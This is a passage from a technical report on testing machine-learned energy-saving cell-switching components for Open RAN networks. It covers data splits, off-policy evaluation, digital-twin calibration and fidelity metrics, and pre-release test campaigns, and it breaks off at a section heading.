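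Splitting the data by time alone is not enough if the component will also run at new sites. *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasting in Bangladesh, tested a model whose inputs were little more than the station and the date. Its $R^2$ was 0.19 with a random split, 0.08 on later years and −0.01 on stations left out of training, which is slightly worse than always predicting the average. The random split left other stations' rainfall for the same day in the training set, so the model could learn that a particular day was wet. A random split of network data can leak information in the same way when a football match affects all the cells around a stadium.

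Random splits raise test scores by varying amounts. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) found that they raised scores for classifying network traffic by at least 3.5% compared with splits by time. *Map-Based Path Loss Prediction in Multiple Cities Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) reports significant overfitting with random splits when predicting how much a radio signal weakens on its way to a receiver. It tests each model on a city left out of that model's training data. A new environment can also make a model nearly useless. When Palaios and colleagues trained on data from a suburb and tested on data from a motorway, $R^2$ for downloads fell to 0.05.

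Suppose an operator has 12 weeks of records from 24 sites. It could train the cell-switching model on 19 sites in weeks 1 to 8, choose the decision threshold using weeks 9 and 10, and test on weeks 11 and 12, scoring the 19 training sites and the five new sites separately. All cells at a site should go into the same group because they share 4G neighbours. A gap of two and a half hours between periods keeps the input windows from overlapping. The operator should not use the test weeks until the end, because choosing the best of 20 versions by test score would make the test data part of training.

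A model can have good average accuracy and still perform poorly at some base stations. *Cellular Predictions on the Move* (2026) trained on 12 weeks of data, validated on the next six and tested on the last six, and found that prediction accuracy varied between base stations. An operator should therefore check accuracy at the worst base stations as well as the average.

### Forecasts and decisions

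Splitting the recorded data by time and site gives a fair score for a load forecast, because the counter records the load at 10:15 regardless of what the model predicted at 10:00. It does not give a fair score for a switch-off decision, because the log records outcomes only for the actions the old rule took.

Testing a model against calculated labels like those of Reiss and colleagues measures only how well it reproduces the calculation. If the calculation is wrong, a model could match the labels 98% of the time and still overload neighbouring cells.

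Acting on a forecast creates a similar problem. Qi, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Forecasting*, point out that most traffic models learn from networks whose settings stay the same. If the operator changes an antenna's power or tilt, users move to other cells and the learned patterns become unreliable. Switching a cell off is a more drastic change, so the forecast error measured before the component goes live may differ from the error afterwards.

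### Estimating a new policy from an old log

Sometimes the old controller happened to do what the new one would have done, and those records are informative. Off-policy evaluation uses them to estimate how well a new policy would perform without running it. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The standard estimate is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\lambda(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

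where $x_i$ is the situation in record $i$, $a_i$ the action that the old policy took and $r_i$ the resulting reward. The fraction is the probability of that action under the new policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the old policy $\lambda$. It gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often.

For example, suppose the old rule switched a cell off 10% of the time across 1,000 similar cases, and the new policy would always switch it off. The 900 records with the cell on get a weight of zero, and the other 100 each get a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$. The reward is 1 if the switch-off saved energy without hurting users and 0 otherwise. If 80 of the 100 switch-offs succeeded, the new policy's estimated average reward is $(80 \times 10)/1{,}000 = 0.8$.

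The estimate rests on only 100 records, which are weighted to represent 1,000 cases. Five more failures among them would lower the estimate by 0.05, ten times as much as five more failures in 1,000 direct trials. If the old rule had switched the cell off in only 1% of cases, the estimate would rest on ten records, each with a weight of 100.

If the old rule never switched the cell off, the records contain no information about the new policy. Every weight is zero, and software that applies the formula without checking for this will report a value of 0, which looks like terrible service but only reflects missing data. To avoid this, the old policy must have some chance of taking every action that the new one might take and that affects the result. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) calls this condition "support".

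Cell-switching rules often fail this condition because they are deterministic. A rule that switches a cell off below 15% load always does so at 14% and never at 16%. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes severe bias when methods that rely on randomness are applied to such logs from ranking systems. Under a deterministic rule, the 10% in the example must have a cause other than chance. Perhaps an engineer switched cells off by hand near an office park on public holidays. If the log doesn't include the reason, the estimate will apply results from holidays to working days.

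In *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization*, Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere (2020) applied the method to antenna tilt, using 309,435 records from live 4G networks. The old rule could tilt an antenna up, tilt it down or leave it unchanged, and it usually left it unchanged. They used logistic regression to estimate the probability that the rule would choose each action. Logistic regression gives every action at least a small probability, even one the rule would never choose, so the estimate can look well defined without evidence to support it.

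They also tried the direct method, which trains a model to predict the outcome of each action and averages its predictions for the actions that the new policy would choose. Its results vary less from sample to sample, but they are biased wherever the model is wrong. Policies trained with either method outperformed the old rule on held-out records, and those trained with the direct method did better. This is encouraging, since the data came from real networks. But the scores were importance-weighted estimates from random splits of the records, and nobody had yet run the new policies on an antenna.

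The basic formula also treats each decision separately, even though a switch-off at midnight affects the loads at one o'clock. If the old rule has a 90% chance of agreeing with the new policy at each of the 32 quarter-hour decisions in an eight-hour night, the two agree throughout on only $0.9^{32} \approx 3\%$ of nights. The data also contain few cases in which several cells were off together. If the old rule switched off two overlapping cells independently, each 10% of the time, both were off in about ten of 1,000 cases, and this is the combination most likely to overload the coverage cell.

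An operator can create the missing records by adding a little randomness to the old rule. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that the choice of logging policy, the rule used while recording data, greatly affects the accuracy of the estimates, and that choosing uniformly among all actions can make them very inaccurate when samples are small. Running the trials where the old and new rules disagree would make more sense. Each trial is still an experiment on paying customers, so the riskiest actions will remain untested.

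### Why reinforcement learning moves to a simulator or twin

Reinforcement learning can also train on a fixed log, but it is especially sensitive to actions missing from the log. Lu and colleagues explain that a neural network may greatly overestimate the value of an action with little or no data, and that repeated updates can amplify the error. Methods such as conservative Q-learning lower the estimated value of these actions, which keeps the new policy closer to the one that produced the log.

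*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) compares three offline methods in a small simulated network with three base stations and five devices. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100, all three methods scored about 95 when users moved predictably. When movement was less predictable, they scored between 81.5 and 84.8, with conservative Q-learning the highest. The paper recommends conservative Q-learning as the default, but its lead of 3 points could be due to chance. Each average comes from 30 runs with a standard deviation of about 50, which gives a standard error of around 9 points. Half of the runs used for training came from an expert policy, which provides better training data than most operators' logs.

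Trying out actions on a live network can degrade service, so engineers usually train these controllers in simulators. A simulator or twin can switch off any combination of cells thousands of times and calculate the effect each time, but its results are only as accurate as its assumptions.

Qi and colleagues generated their data partly by simulation because operators' logs are commercially sensitive and experiments on live settings are costly. They took real traffic and site data for 31,900 cells in Nanchang, varied the antenna settings, and used the radio simulator Sionna to recalculate which cell served each user. They used the results to train MobiWM, a model that predicts how traffic responds to changed settings. The training and test sets came from separate map squares but covered the same week, so the test gives little evidence of how well MobiWM would predict traffic in later weeks.

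The researchers then trained controllers inside MobiWM and several rival models and replayed the resulting policies in Sionna on 20 maps held back from training. On the urban maps with varying antenna settings, the policy from MobiWM raised traffic per watt of transmit power to 3.6 times its original level. The policy from MobiFM-WM, a rival that had predicted traffic about as accurately on the same kind of data, cut traffic per watt by 69%. Good average accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee a good controller, because training pushes a policy towards the actions with the highest predicted reward, including any whose benefit the model overestimates.

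A test in the model used to train the policy might have missed this failure, because that model would repeat the overstatement. The replay in Sionna is a better check, but Sionna is not as independent as the paper claims, because it also generated the training data. An error in how Sionna models buildings, for example, would affect both the training data and the replay. It is safest to test in a second twin with different assumptions, or to correct the first twin with live measurements that were not used in training.

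### MORPH: combining measurements and simulation

A training environment can also draw on several sources. *MORPH* (Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues, 2026) did this for a controller that divides the 106 resource blocks of one cell among three services. Up to 14 devices share the cell: three need low delay, three need broadband and eight are simple connected machines. The requirements were a delay of at most 400 milliseconds for the low-delay devices, at least 5 megabits per second for the broadband devices, and service for at least 95% of the machines.

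The system has three sources of throughput figures:

- measurements from OpenAirInterface, an open-source 5G software stack, running with a simulated radio link
- a formula that uses the coding rates OpenAirInterface actually chose at each signal strength
- a faster simulator of the radio signal alone, which leaves out delays and overhead from the rest of the software

The measurements include those overheads but are slow to collect. The team therefore measured throughput with all 106 blocks and scaled it down in proportion for smaller shares. The reward for the combined controller is

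$$R = \lambda\,\hat{T}_{\text{measured}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{T}_{\text{simulated}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ (a mixing weight here, unrelated to the old policy above). If the measurements give 40 megabits per second for an allocation and the simulator gives 60, the controller trains on 50. Averaging reduces the simulator's optimism in this case but does not remove it.

The team compared this combined controller with one trained only on measurements and one trained only on simulation. In a factory scenario, the combined controller had the lowest delay and fewer violations of the limits, but broadband was slower. In a stadium, it gave the highest broadband throughput. In a smart city, it served the most machines, but broadband performance was worse. These trade-offs follow the priorities the team set in each scenario.

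The final test ran in the same OpenAirInterface set-up that supplied the measurements. This may have favoured the combined controller over the simulation-only one, but it can't explain its advantage over the controller trained purely on measurements. A larger limitation is that the set-up activated devices one at a time to avoid overloading the computer, so the test left out competition between devices, a large part of what makes sharing a cell difficult. Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues acknowledge this and present MORPH as a way to improve the training signal.

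### The ETRI workflow for a complete rApp

A trained model still has to become a working application. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A development and validation framework for AI/ML-driven rApps in open RAN*, took an energy-saving rApp through the whole process at ETRI, a South Korean research institute, together with Northeastern University. Their workflow has five stages:

1. generate data in an emulator
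2. train the model offline
3. package it in a container with the code that connects it to the controller
4. install it on the non-real-time controller
5. let it control the emulated network

The emulated network, built with a product from the test company VIAVI, had six coverage cells, six capacity cells and 50 users on foot. A recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence, forecast each cell's load and number of users at the next time step. The rApp then switched off cells whose forecasts were below set thresholds. Only the forecast was learned, so engineers could test it on held-out data and inspect the switching rule separately.

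Much of the work went into translating data between systems, where a small mistake can make a good model fail. If the emulator reports a 40% load as 0.4 but the rApp reads loads as percentages, every cell will look almost empty and the rApp may switch them all off. The framework checks units, reporting intervals and permitted values. It also logs each measurement with the resulting decision and configuration change, so engineers can trace a wrong switch-off to its cause.

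In the demonstration, the chosen cell changed from active to inactive and power consumption dropped. Kim and colleagues describe this as functional validation and report no comparison with a simple rule or an always-on network. The result is good evidence that the software worked end to end, but it does little to show that the software would save energy elsewhere, because the same emulator supplied the training data and ran the final test.

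For the cell-switching component, the most useful result of offline testing may be a list of the switch-off effects that cannot be estimated from the log. The test report can give the number of records behind each estimated effect, alongside the forecast errors for later weeks and new sites. Where that number is close to zero, as it will be for most combinations of neighbouring cells, the operator has to rely on the twin but also has the fewest records for checking whether the twin is right.

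## Building a digital twin and measuring how closely it matches the network

To predict the effect of switching off a capacity cell, a twin has to estimate which cell each device would move to, how good its signal would be there and how many resource blocks it would need. Each estimate depends on the one before, so an error in signal strength carries through to the predicted load.

In *Digital Twin for O-RAN Towards 6G*, Nguyen, Sun and colleagues (2024) propose building a twin from separate models for radio and movement, for traffic, for the RAN and for computing resources. For a component like the cell-switching one, it helps to distinguish six layers of the twin: terrain and buildings, radio propagation, antennas and devices, traffic and movement, protocol software, and controllers.

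### The layers of a RAN twin

The bottom layer of the digital twin is a three-dimensional map. For an outdoor site, *Adaptive Calibration of RF Digital Twins via Budget-Constrained Radio Measurement Selection* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Jafari, 2026) took building outlines from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and extended them upwards into solid blocks. It then added trees with cylindrical trunks and cone-shaped crowns. Each type of object also needs a material, because concrete, glass and leaves reflect and absorb radio waves differently. Typical errors are missing trees, wrong building heights and wrong materials.

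Even a single room is hard to model. Rauf, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying System Level KPI Deviations of Sionna RT*, built a digital replica of a laboratory measuring 3.45 by 5.4 metres. For 20 positions, they fed both simulated and measured radio channels into a real 5G base station and modem, then compared the results. Errors were high near the cupboards and under the table because the team had modelled thin plywood and metal table legs as ordinary wood.

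The propagation layer calculates path gain, the fraction of a transmitter's power that reaches a given spot. A statistical model estimates it using a formula for distance plus random variation, which gives realistic values for a typical street but not for a particular one. Ray tracing uses the map to follow many rays from the antenna as they reflect off walls, bend around corners or scatter, then adds up those that reach the receiver.

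Two rays strengthen each other if their waves arrive in step and cancel if they arrive half a wavelength apart. At 3.5 GHz, half a wavelength is about 4.3 centimetres, so a wall 2 or 3 centimetres out of place can turn a strong spot into a weak one. City maps are rarely that precise. *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (2025) describes a calibration method that estimates and corrects these timing errors, and reports much better power predictions than methods that ignore them. A simpler remedy is to average the power over small areas, such as the 2-by-2-metre squares that Beyraghi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2025) use in *Data-Driven Deployment of Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces in Cellular Networks*.

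Their twin covers 36 cells of a commercial UK network and uses the operator's real antenna directions and tilts. But it takes the shape of each beam from a standard 3GPP formula and gives each device one idealized antenna that receives equally well from all directions. Real phones are in hands, pockets and cars, which usually weaken the signal. A wrong tilt in the operator's records also causes errors, because it shifts the edge of the cell in the twin and changes which devices a neighbouring cell would have to take over.

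Traffic and movement are probably the hardest layer to fill in because KPM counters give totals for each cell, not users' positions. A capacity cell using 20 blocks may be serving ten people near the mast or four at the edge of the cell. If that cell is switched off, the two groups could need very different numbers of blocks from the coverage cell. Traces from individual devices can narrow down the possibilities if the operator collects them.

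The protocol layer covers scheduling, handovers and retransmissions. A twin can reduce these to a formula for throughput, simulate every packet, or run real base-station software. The main difficulty is that vendors keep their schedulers secret, so a twin built on open-source software may divide a cell's capacity among users differently than the operator's equipment does.

The controllers are the easiest layer to reproduce because the operator can connect the same xApp or rApp to the twin. Most errors come from data formats and timing. For example, a component that gets new measurements every second in the twin will work from much older data in a live network that reports every 15 minutes.

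### What the main platforms reproduce

Sionna, the ray tracer that Qi and colleagues used to generate training data, covers the first three layers and leaves the rest to other software. Before calibration, its predictions can be far from the measurements. For *AIRMap*, Saeizadeh, Tehrani-Moayyed and colleagues (2025) measured signals along a route on a Boston campus and ran Sionna at its most detailed setting for the same locations. The correlation between predictions and measurements was only 0.40, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together exactly. Part of the error may come from treating every building surface as concrete.

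NVIDIA, which develops Sionna, also offers the Aerial Omniverse Digital Twin, which connects ray tracing to real base-station software. In *NVIDIA AI Aerial* (2025), Cohen-Arazi, Roe and colleagues used the twin with a map of Berlin and traced 500,000 rays from a base station. A neural network that estimates the radio channel raised upload throughput by more than 40% in the twin and again in a laboratory test. But the laboratory test used emulated phones and a standard statistical channel, so the agreement is not evidence that the twin matches Berlin. NVIDIA promises that a design validated in the twin "behaves predictably in the field", but its description of the platform includes no measured errors.

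Colosseum uses real radios and emulates only the air between them. It has 128 radio nodes that can run protocol software such as OpenAirInterface. Cables carry the nodes' signals to processors, which apply delays and losses that a ray tracer has calculated in advance for a chosen site. The processors can load new values every millisecond to imitate movement. They keep only four signal paths for each link, so some of the ray tracer's detail is lost. *Colosseum* (2024) reviews how researchers have used the system to develop O-RAN control applications, including ones for sharing radio capacity.

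ns-O-RAN simulates the base stations and phones too. In *ns-O-RAN* (2023), Lacava, Sivaraj and colleagues connected the network simulator ns-3 to a real near-real-time controller over E2, so that an xApp can move from the simulation to a real network without changes. The simulator handles every packet but uses 3GPP's statistical channel, so it does not reproduce a particular street and is, on its own, a simulator rather than a twin. The 2023 version accepted only handover commands, so it could test a traffic-steering xApp, as *Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks* (2022) had done with an earlier version, but not an xApp that switches cells off.

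In *TwinRAN*, Deshpande, Sulkaj and Kellerer (2025) wrote an xApp that copies live E2 measurements into Microsoft's Azure cloud, where each device has a record of its location, signal strength and error rates. TwinRAN has no propagation model of its own, so the team passed copies of these records to ns-3 to answer what-if questions. The records match the network closely because they are copies of its measurements, so the match is not evidence that the twin can predict the effect of a switch-off.

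### Percentage error, decibels and correlation

For counters such as load and throughput, the usual measure of fidelity is percentage error:

$$E_{\%} = 100 \times \frac{|y_{\text{twin}} - y_{\text{real}}|}{y_{\text{real}}}$$

If a coverage cell reports 40% load and the twin predicts 48%, the relative error is 20% and the absolute error is 8 percentage points. Relative error exaggerates mistakes in quiet cells and understates them in full ones. Predicting 4% for a cell at 2% load gives a relative error of 100% but is harmless. Predicting 85% for a cell at 95% load gives a relative error of only 10.5%, but could lead the operator to approve a switch-off that overloads the cell.

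Signal power can vary by a factor of a billion across a network, so engineers compare it in decibels (dB):

$$E_{\text{dB}} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{twin}}}{P_{\text{real}}}$$

An error of +3 dB means that the twin predicts about twice the real power, and +10 dB means ten times. Engineers usually give power levels in dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), so the error is the predicted level minus the measured one. If the twin predicts −95 dBm and a phone measures −100 dBm, the error is +5 dB, which means the prediction is about 3.2 times the real power. Calling this a 5% error, because 5 is 5% of 100, would greatly understate it.

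Correlation only measures whether two series rise and fall together:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_n (x_n-\bar{x})(y_n-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_n (x_n-\bar{x})^2 \sum_n (y_n-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Correlation does not detect a constant error between a twin and the real network, because the formula subtracts each series' own average. In *Colosseum as a Digital Twin*, Villa, Tehrani-Moayyed and colleagues (2023) compared Colosseum with Arena, a real indoor test network. Across their experiments, the average correlation was 0.987 for throughput and 0.982 for signal quality. For one phone, the correlation for signal quality was 0.994, even though the twin's values differed from the real ones by a steady 5 dB.

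The throughput match is also weaker evidence of the twin's accuracy than it seems. In the cellular tests, the team sent 5 megabits per second to each device, and the stationary devices could receive nearly all of it in both systems. A heavier load would have been a harder test of the twin.

### Calibration step by step

Calibration adjusts the twin until its outputs are closer to the measurements. For a RAN twin it usually involves these steps:

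1. Choose which parameters to adjust, such as wall materials, antenna gains or the positions of users.
2. Set aside measurements from some places and times for the final test.
3. Run the twin for the remaining places and times, and compare its outputs with the measurements.
4. Change the parameters to reduce the error, and repeat until it stops falling.
5. Fix the parameters and measure the error on the data set aside.

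In the simplest version, which Sagduyu and colleagues study, the only parameter is a constant offset. If $d_i$ is the twin's prediction at location $i$, $r_i$ the measurement and $k$ the number of measured locations, then

$$\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(d_i - r_i), \qquad \tilde{d}_i = d_i - \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the average error and $\tilde{d}_i$ the corrected prediction. The invented example below uses four places to calculate the offset and two to test it. The powers are in dBm and the errors in dB.

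| Place | Measured | Twin | Error | Corrected twin | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 1 | −80 | −75 | +5 | −82 | −2 |
| Fit 2 | −92 | −84 | +8 | −91 | +1 |
| Fit 3 | −101 | −92 | +9 | −99 | +2 |
| Fit 4 | −95 | −89 | +6 | −96 | −1 |
| Test, open street | −90 | −84 | +6 | −91 | −1 |
| Test, cell edge | −112 | −96 | +16 | −103 | +9 |

The offset is $(5+8+9+6)/4 = 7$ dB. It cuts the average absolute error at the four fitted places from 7 to 1.5 dB, and it works on the open street. But at the cell edge, perhaps behind a building missing from the map, the twin's signal is still almost eight times too strong.

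The choice of measurement locations matters most when there are few of them. Sagduyu and colleagues measured 30 locations and checked how well smaller selections could estimate the average error of all 30. With three or fewer randomly chosen locations, the estimated offset was sometimes far off. Spreading the measurements over places with strong and weak predicted signals helped, and the best method also took more measurements where the errors had varied most. These methods can estimate the offset from few measurements, but the corrected twin may still be wrong at individual locations.

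Sionna can adjust many parameters at once because it is differentiable, which means it can calculate how a small change in a parameter, such as the conductivity of concrete, would affect each prediction. Software then repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. *Sionna RT* (2023) points out that the aim is to find the materials that best predict the measurements, which need not be the real ones. The same can happen with network settings. In *OpenTwin* (2026), most of them moved away from their true values even as the twin's measurements improved.

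The benefit of calibrating a twin's building materials varies a lot. On the UK network, *Site-Specific RIS Deployment in Cellular Networks via Calibrated Ray Tracing* (2025) compared average signal strength in 70 small regions of a city centre. Calibration moved the mean error from −5.69 to −0.32 dB and cut the standard deviation from 5.71 to 2.57 dB. On a university campus in Nebraska, *Automatic Network Planning with Digital Radio Twin* (2025) reduced the mean squared error by only 9%, to 113.78, by calibrating materials. If that figure is in squared decibels, the typical error fell from about 11.2 to 10.7 dB.

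The two studies are not directly comparable, because averaging over regions smooths out local errors and the UK comparison left out outliers. Still, more accurate material properties can't fix a twin whose main errors have other causes. In *Learning Radio Environments by Differentiable Ray Tracing* (2023), large errors remained in an entrance hall after conventional material calibration because the three-dimensional model of the hall was too simple. A more flexible method that represented the materials with a neural network avoided this problem.

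Saeizadeh and colleagues replaced the ray tracer with a neural network, AIRMap. They trained it on 1.2 million simulated maps of signal strength, then adjusted it with 20% of their Boston measurements. They kept the fitting and test points in separate areas to prevent leakage. The median error was about 5%, compared with over 50% for conventional simulators. If these are percentages of decibel values, a 5% error on a 100 dB loss is 5 dB, which is good but means the power is off by a factor of about three. All the measurements came from one transmitter and one route, so the result may not carry over to other sites.

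For cell switching, the twin has to predict the load on the coverage cell as well as signal strength. The most useful test data may come from nights when the old rule or maintenance work switched a capacity cell off. An operator could calibrate the twin on ordinary days and then check whether it predicts that load on those nights.

### Baselines, busy hours and cell edges

An error of 6% is hard to judge without knowing how much the real network varies from day to day. If a cell's load at six in the evening differs by 5% between two ordinary Tuesdays with the same settings, a twin with an error of 6% is about as good as anyone could expect, and further calibration would mostly fit noise. If the load differs by only 1%, the twin still has a lot of room for improvement. For a simulated network, the equivalent baseline is the difference between two runs of the same configuration with different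 random seeds.

In *TiamiTwin* (2026), a twin for detecting drones by radio, the ray tracer overestimated received power on a ground-level link by about 12 dB, a factor of 16. The gap stayed roughly between 10.5 and 13 dB across eight random seeds, so chance explains little of the error.

A simpler model is another useful baseline. In TiamiTwin's evaluation, the measured delay spread, which describes how far apart in time the copies of a signal arrive, was 605 nanoseconds. The ray tracer's average was 191 nanoseconds, and a statistical model's median was 232. The statistical model was slightly closer, so the extra work of ray tracing did not improve accuracy for this quantity.

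Averages can hide the errors that matter most. If a twin is off by 2% in 88 of a day's 96 quarter-hours and by 25% in the other eight, its mean error is 3.9% and its median error is 2%. Those eight quarter-hours could be the morning rush, when the component has to switch cells back on in time.

The same can happen at cell edges. After calibration, the errors on the UK network had a standard deviation of 2.57 dB. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about one region in 20 is off by more than 5 dB, not counting the outliers excluded from the comparison. An operator would want to inspect those outliers first, since a switch-off might open a coverage hole in some of those places. A good fidelity report therefore lists errors separately for busy hours and weak-signal areas. It also separates overestimates of signal strength from underestimates, because overestimates make a switch-off look safer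 than it is.

Some descriptions use "fidelity" to mean the range of functions a twin covers. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels, from level 0, which covers basics such as traffic flows, to level 2, which covers the whole RAN, including energy efficiency. They expect a level 2 twin to match the real network closely, but covering every function does not guarantee accurate predictions, so an operator should ask for a twin's measured errors as well as its level.

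### Detail, area and speed

A more detailed twin usually covers a smaller area or runs more slowly. The figures below come from different hardware and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Area and detail | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sionna, as Saeizadeh and colleagues used it | One transmitter, maps 0.5 to 3 km across, up to 14 interactions per ray | 0.265 seconds per map |
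| AIRMap | Maps of the same size, path gain only | About 4 milliseconds per map |
| Colosseum | Up to 1 km² and 80 MHz, with real protocol software | Real time, after about 36 hours of preparation for Arena |
| ns-O-RAN | 5 base stations and 12 devices, every packet | 439 seconds for 2 simulated seconds |
| TwinRAN | 8 cells and about 800 devices, current state only | Azure records lag by under 100 milliseconds, at $40 an hour |

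The ns-O-RAN example ran about 220 times slower than real time. At that rate, a single 15-minute reporting period would take 55 hours to simulate. That is too slow for testing a whole night of cell switching, though it may be fine for a handover that takes a few seconds.

Building Colosseum's digital twin of Arena took about 36 hours. Ray tracing took 14 hours and 21 minutes, simplifying the results took 2 hours and 33 minutes, and installing them took 19 and a half hours. Villa and colleagues needed to do this only once, but an operator would have to repeat much of it after moving an antenna.

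Saeizadeh and colleagues found that ray tracing improved little beyond 14 interactions per ray, although they compared the results with Sionna's most detailed setting rather than with measurements. AIRMap is about 60 times faster than Sionna set to 14 interactions. Before calibration, however, AIRMap also reproduces the ray tracer's errors because it was trained on simulated maps.

TwinRAN costs $5 per cell per hour, or about $44,000 per cell for a year of running continuously. The cell-switching model of Reiss and colleagues would save at most about €310 per cell a year. Deshpande and colleagues consider TwinRAN too expensive to run continuously across a whole network and suggest using it in limited areas for limited periods.

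A twin can test cell switching without repeating the ray tracing for each combination of active cells. The path gain from a cell to a given spot does not depend on which other cells are on, so the twin can calculate one map per cell and reuse it. At 0.265 seconds per map, the 60 cells in the Deutsche Telekom area would take about 16 seconds. Most of the computing time can then go to simulating traffic, handovers and scheduling, which change when a cell switches off.

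## Testing a component in the twin before release

Once an operator knows roughly how far the twin's signal levels and loads are from the real network's, it can connect the cell-switching component to the twin and let the component switch cells there. 3GPP's emulation step is optional and has no pass mark, so the operator has to design the test campaign itself. In a campaign, the operator judges the component over many simulated days, whereas the twin in *OpenTwin* screens each action just before the network applies it.

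### From installation to a decision

A campaign for the cell-switching component could run as follows:

1. Install the rApp and xApp on the type of controller that the live network uses.
2. Load a scenario with the cells, users and traffic to simulate.
3. Run the existing switching rule as a baseline.
4. Run the learned component in closed loop on the same scenario.
5. Compare energy use and service quality.
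6. Accept or reject the component against limits fixed before the first run.

*The xApp Store* (2025) describes a test controller that runs an xApp against a simulated 5G network and compares its behaviour with its manifest, a file that describes what the application should do. The team looked at four controller implementations but built the test controller on only one, because the team's own xApps were written for it. The paper names poor portability as a key challenge, so a pass on one controller is weak evidence that an xApp will work on another.

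Errors can also occur when an xApp moves from a simulated base station to a real one. In *MANATEE*, Montebugnoli, Bonati and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers have to manually change the xApp's connection addresses, register it again and check its health probes. Their platform automates these steps. Without such a tool, it makes sense to repeat a short test after every move.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a group of sites uses 100 kilowatt-hours a night with every cell on, 80 under the existing rule and 72 under the learned component. The component saves 28% compared with leaving every cell on, but only 10% compared with the rule it would replace. Savings also depend on traffic. *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* reports a gain at low load that almost disappeared at high load, so an average would depend mostly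 on how many quiet hours the scenario contained.

The baseline and the component should also face the same traffic and random events. In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) tested several ways of settling conflicts between applications under the same 20 sets of random conditions and compared the results pair by pair. They measured the share of decisions made while a signal was too weak, and the difference between their method and a fixed priority had a margin of error of ±1.6 percentage points. Treating the runs as unrelated would have given roughly ±2.3.

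Their results also show why a component needs absolute limits as well as a comparison with the baseline. Their method cut the share of weak-signal decisions from 78.5% to 58.2%. That is a clear improvement, but an operator that wanted adequate signal 95% of the time would still reject it. (The share may be so high partly because these conflicts arise mainly where the signal is already weak.)

Limits for the cell-switching component might look like this. The numbers are invented.

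| Measure | Limit in the twin |
|---|---|
| Energy | At least 5% below the existing rule over a simulated week |
| Throughput | Share of users below 5 megabits per second at most 1 percentage point above the rule's, in every hour |
| Coverage-cell load | At most 84% |
| Repeated switching | No cell changes state more than four times a night |
| Lost measurements | Affected capacity cells are on within one reporting period |
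| Coverage holes | None |

The load limit includes a margin for the twin's error. If the operator wants no more than 90% load in the live network, and the twin has underestimated busy-hour load by up to 6 percentage points, the limit in the twin is 84%.

### ONDT: a three-day run with commercial controllers

*ONDT*, published in October 2026 by researchers from i2CAT, Juniper Networks and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, carried out most of these steps. Juniper supplied both controllers, and Keysight's RICtest emulated the base stations. The ONDT software installs the rApp and xApp, starts the chosen scenario, collects the results and then removes the applications.

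The team took three sites from an operator's data, one each with high, moderate and low load. Each site had a 5G capacity cell with 100 MHz of bandwidth and coverage cells with 50 MHz, which carried the traffic of the original 4G carriers. The team reproduced the recorded loads by fixing each device's throughput and varying the number of active devices. The scenario covered 72 hours, with peaks of 1,000 active devices and 4 gigabits per second in total. The service target was 5 megabits per second per user, with an outage tolerance of 15%.

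The first run had no applications and served as the baseline. In the second, the xApp collected measurements and the rApp used them to decide which capacity cells to switch. The rApp sent its decisions to the xApp as A1 policies, which the xApp turned into E2 commands. The rApp acted only after its measurements had been stable for a set period, to prevent repeated switching. Average energy use fell by about 35%, while outage rose by 3 to 4 percentage points.

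ONDT validated the workflow, not the algorithm, as the paper itself states. It refers readers to earlier work by Reiss and colleagues for the model. The 35% saving is relative to a network without the applications, so it does not show whether the model beats a simple rule. The paper also reports the increase in outage but not the total outage, which an operator would need to compare with the 15% tolerance.

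The team disregarded some brief drops in throughput because the emulator produced them whenever the number of devices changed. That is reasonable in a test of the software, but a release test would need an emulator without this fault. A cell that wakes too late does the most harm when the number of devices rises suddenly, which is also when the emulator adds its own drops.

### Ordinary days and rare events

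Most runs should cover ordinary days, including weekends and holidays, at sites with different loads. The traffic should come from weeks outside the training data. These runs give the best estimate of the energy savings, but they will contain few situations in which switching cells off is dangerous.

Suppose a stadium crowd fills a coverage cell when a match ends, ten minutes into a 15-minute reporting period. The cell was at 40% load until then, so the counter reports an average of 60%. A component that wakes the capacity cell at 80% will do nothing until the next report, by which time the coverage cell will have been full for 20 minutes. Engineers can test this delay in the twin by moving the end of the match to different points in the reporting period.

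To test a site failure, testers can shut down a neighbouring site in the twin while the capacity cells are asleep. The failed site's users move to the remaining coverage cells, and the component should wake the capacity cells to share the load. The test should also cut off the failed site's measurements, because a base station without power sends no reports.

Missing measurements need separate tests because software that records a missing load as zero can make the busiest cell in the area look empty. Engineers could drop 5% of reports at random, deliver some a period late, or repeat an old value for an hour. The safe response is usually to keep the capacity cell on or hand control to the fallback. Commercial tools can inject some faults automatically. For example, VIAVI's *TeraVM AI RSG* can cut throughput by 30% in selected cells.

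### REASON: small errors in the inputs

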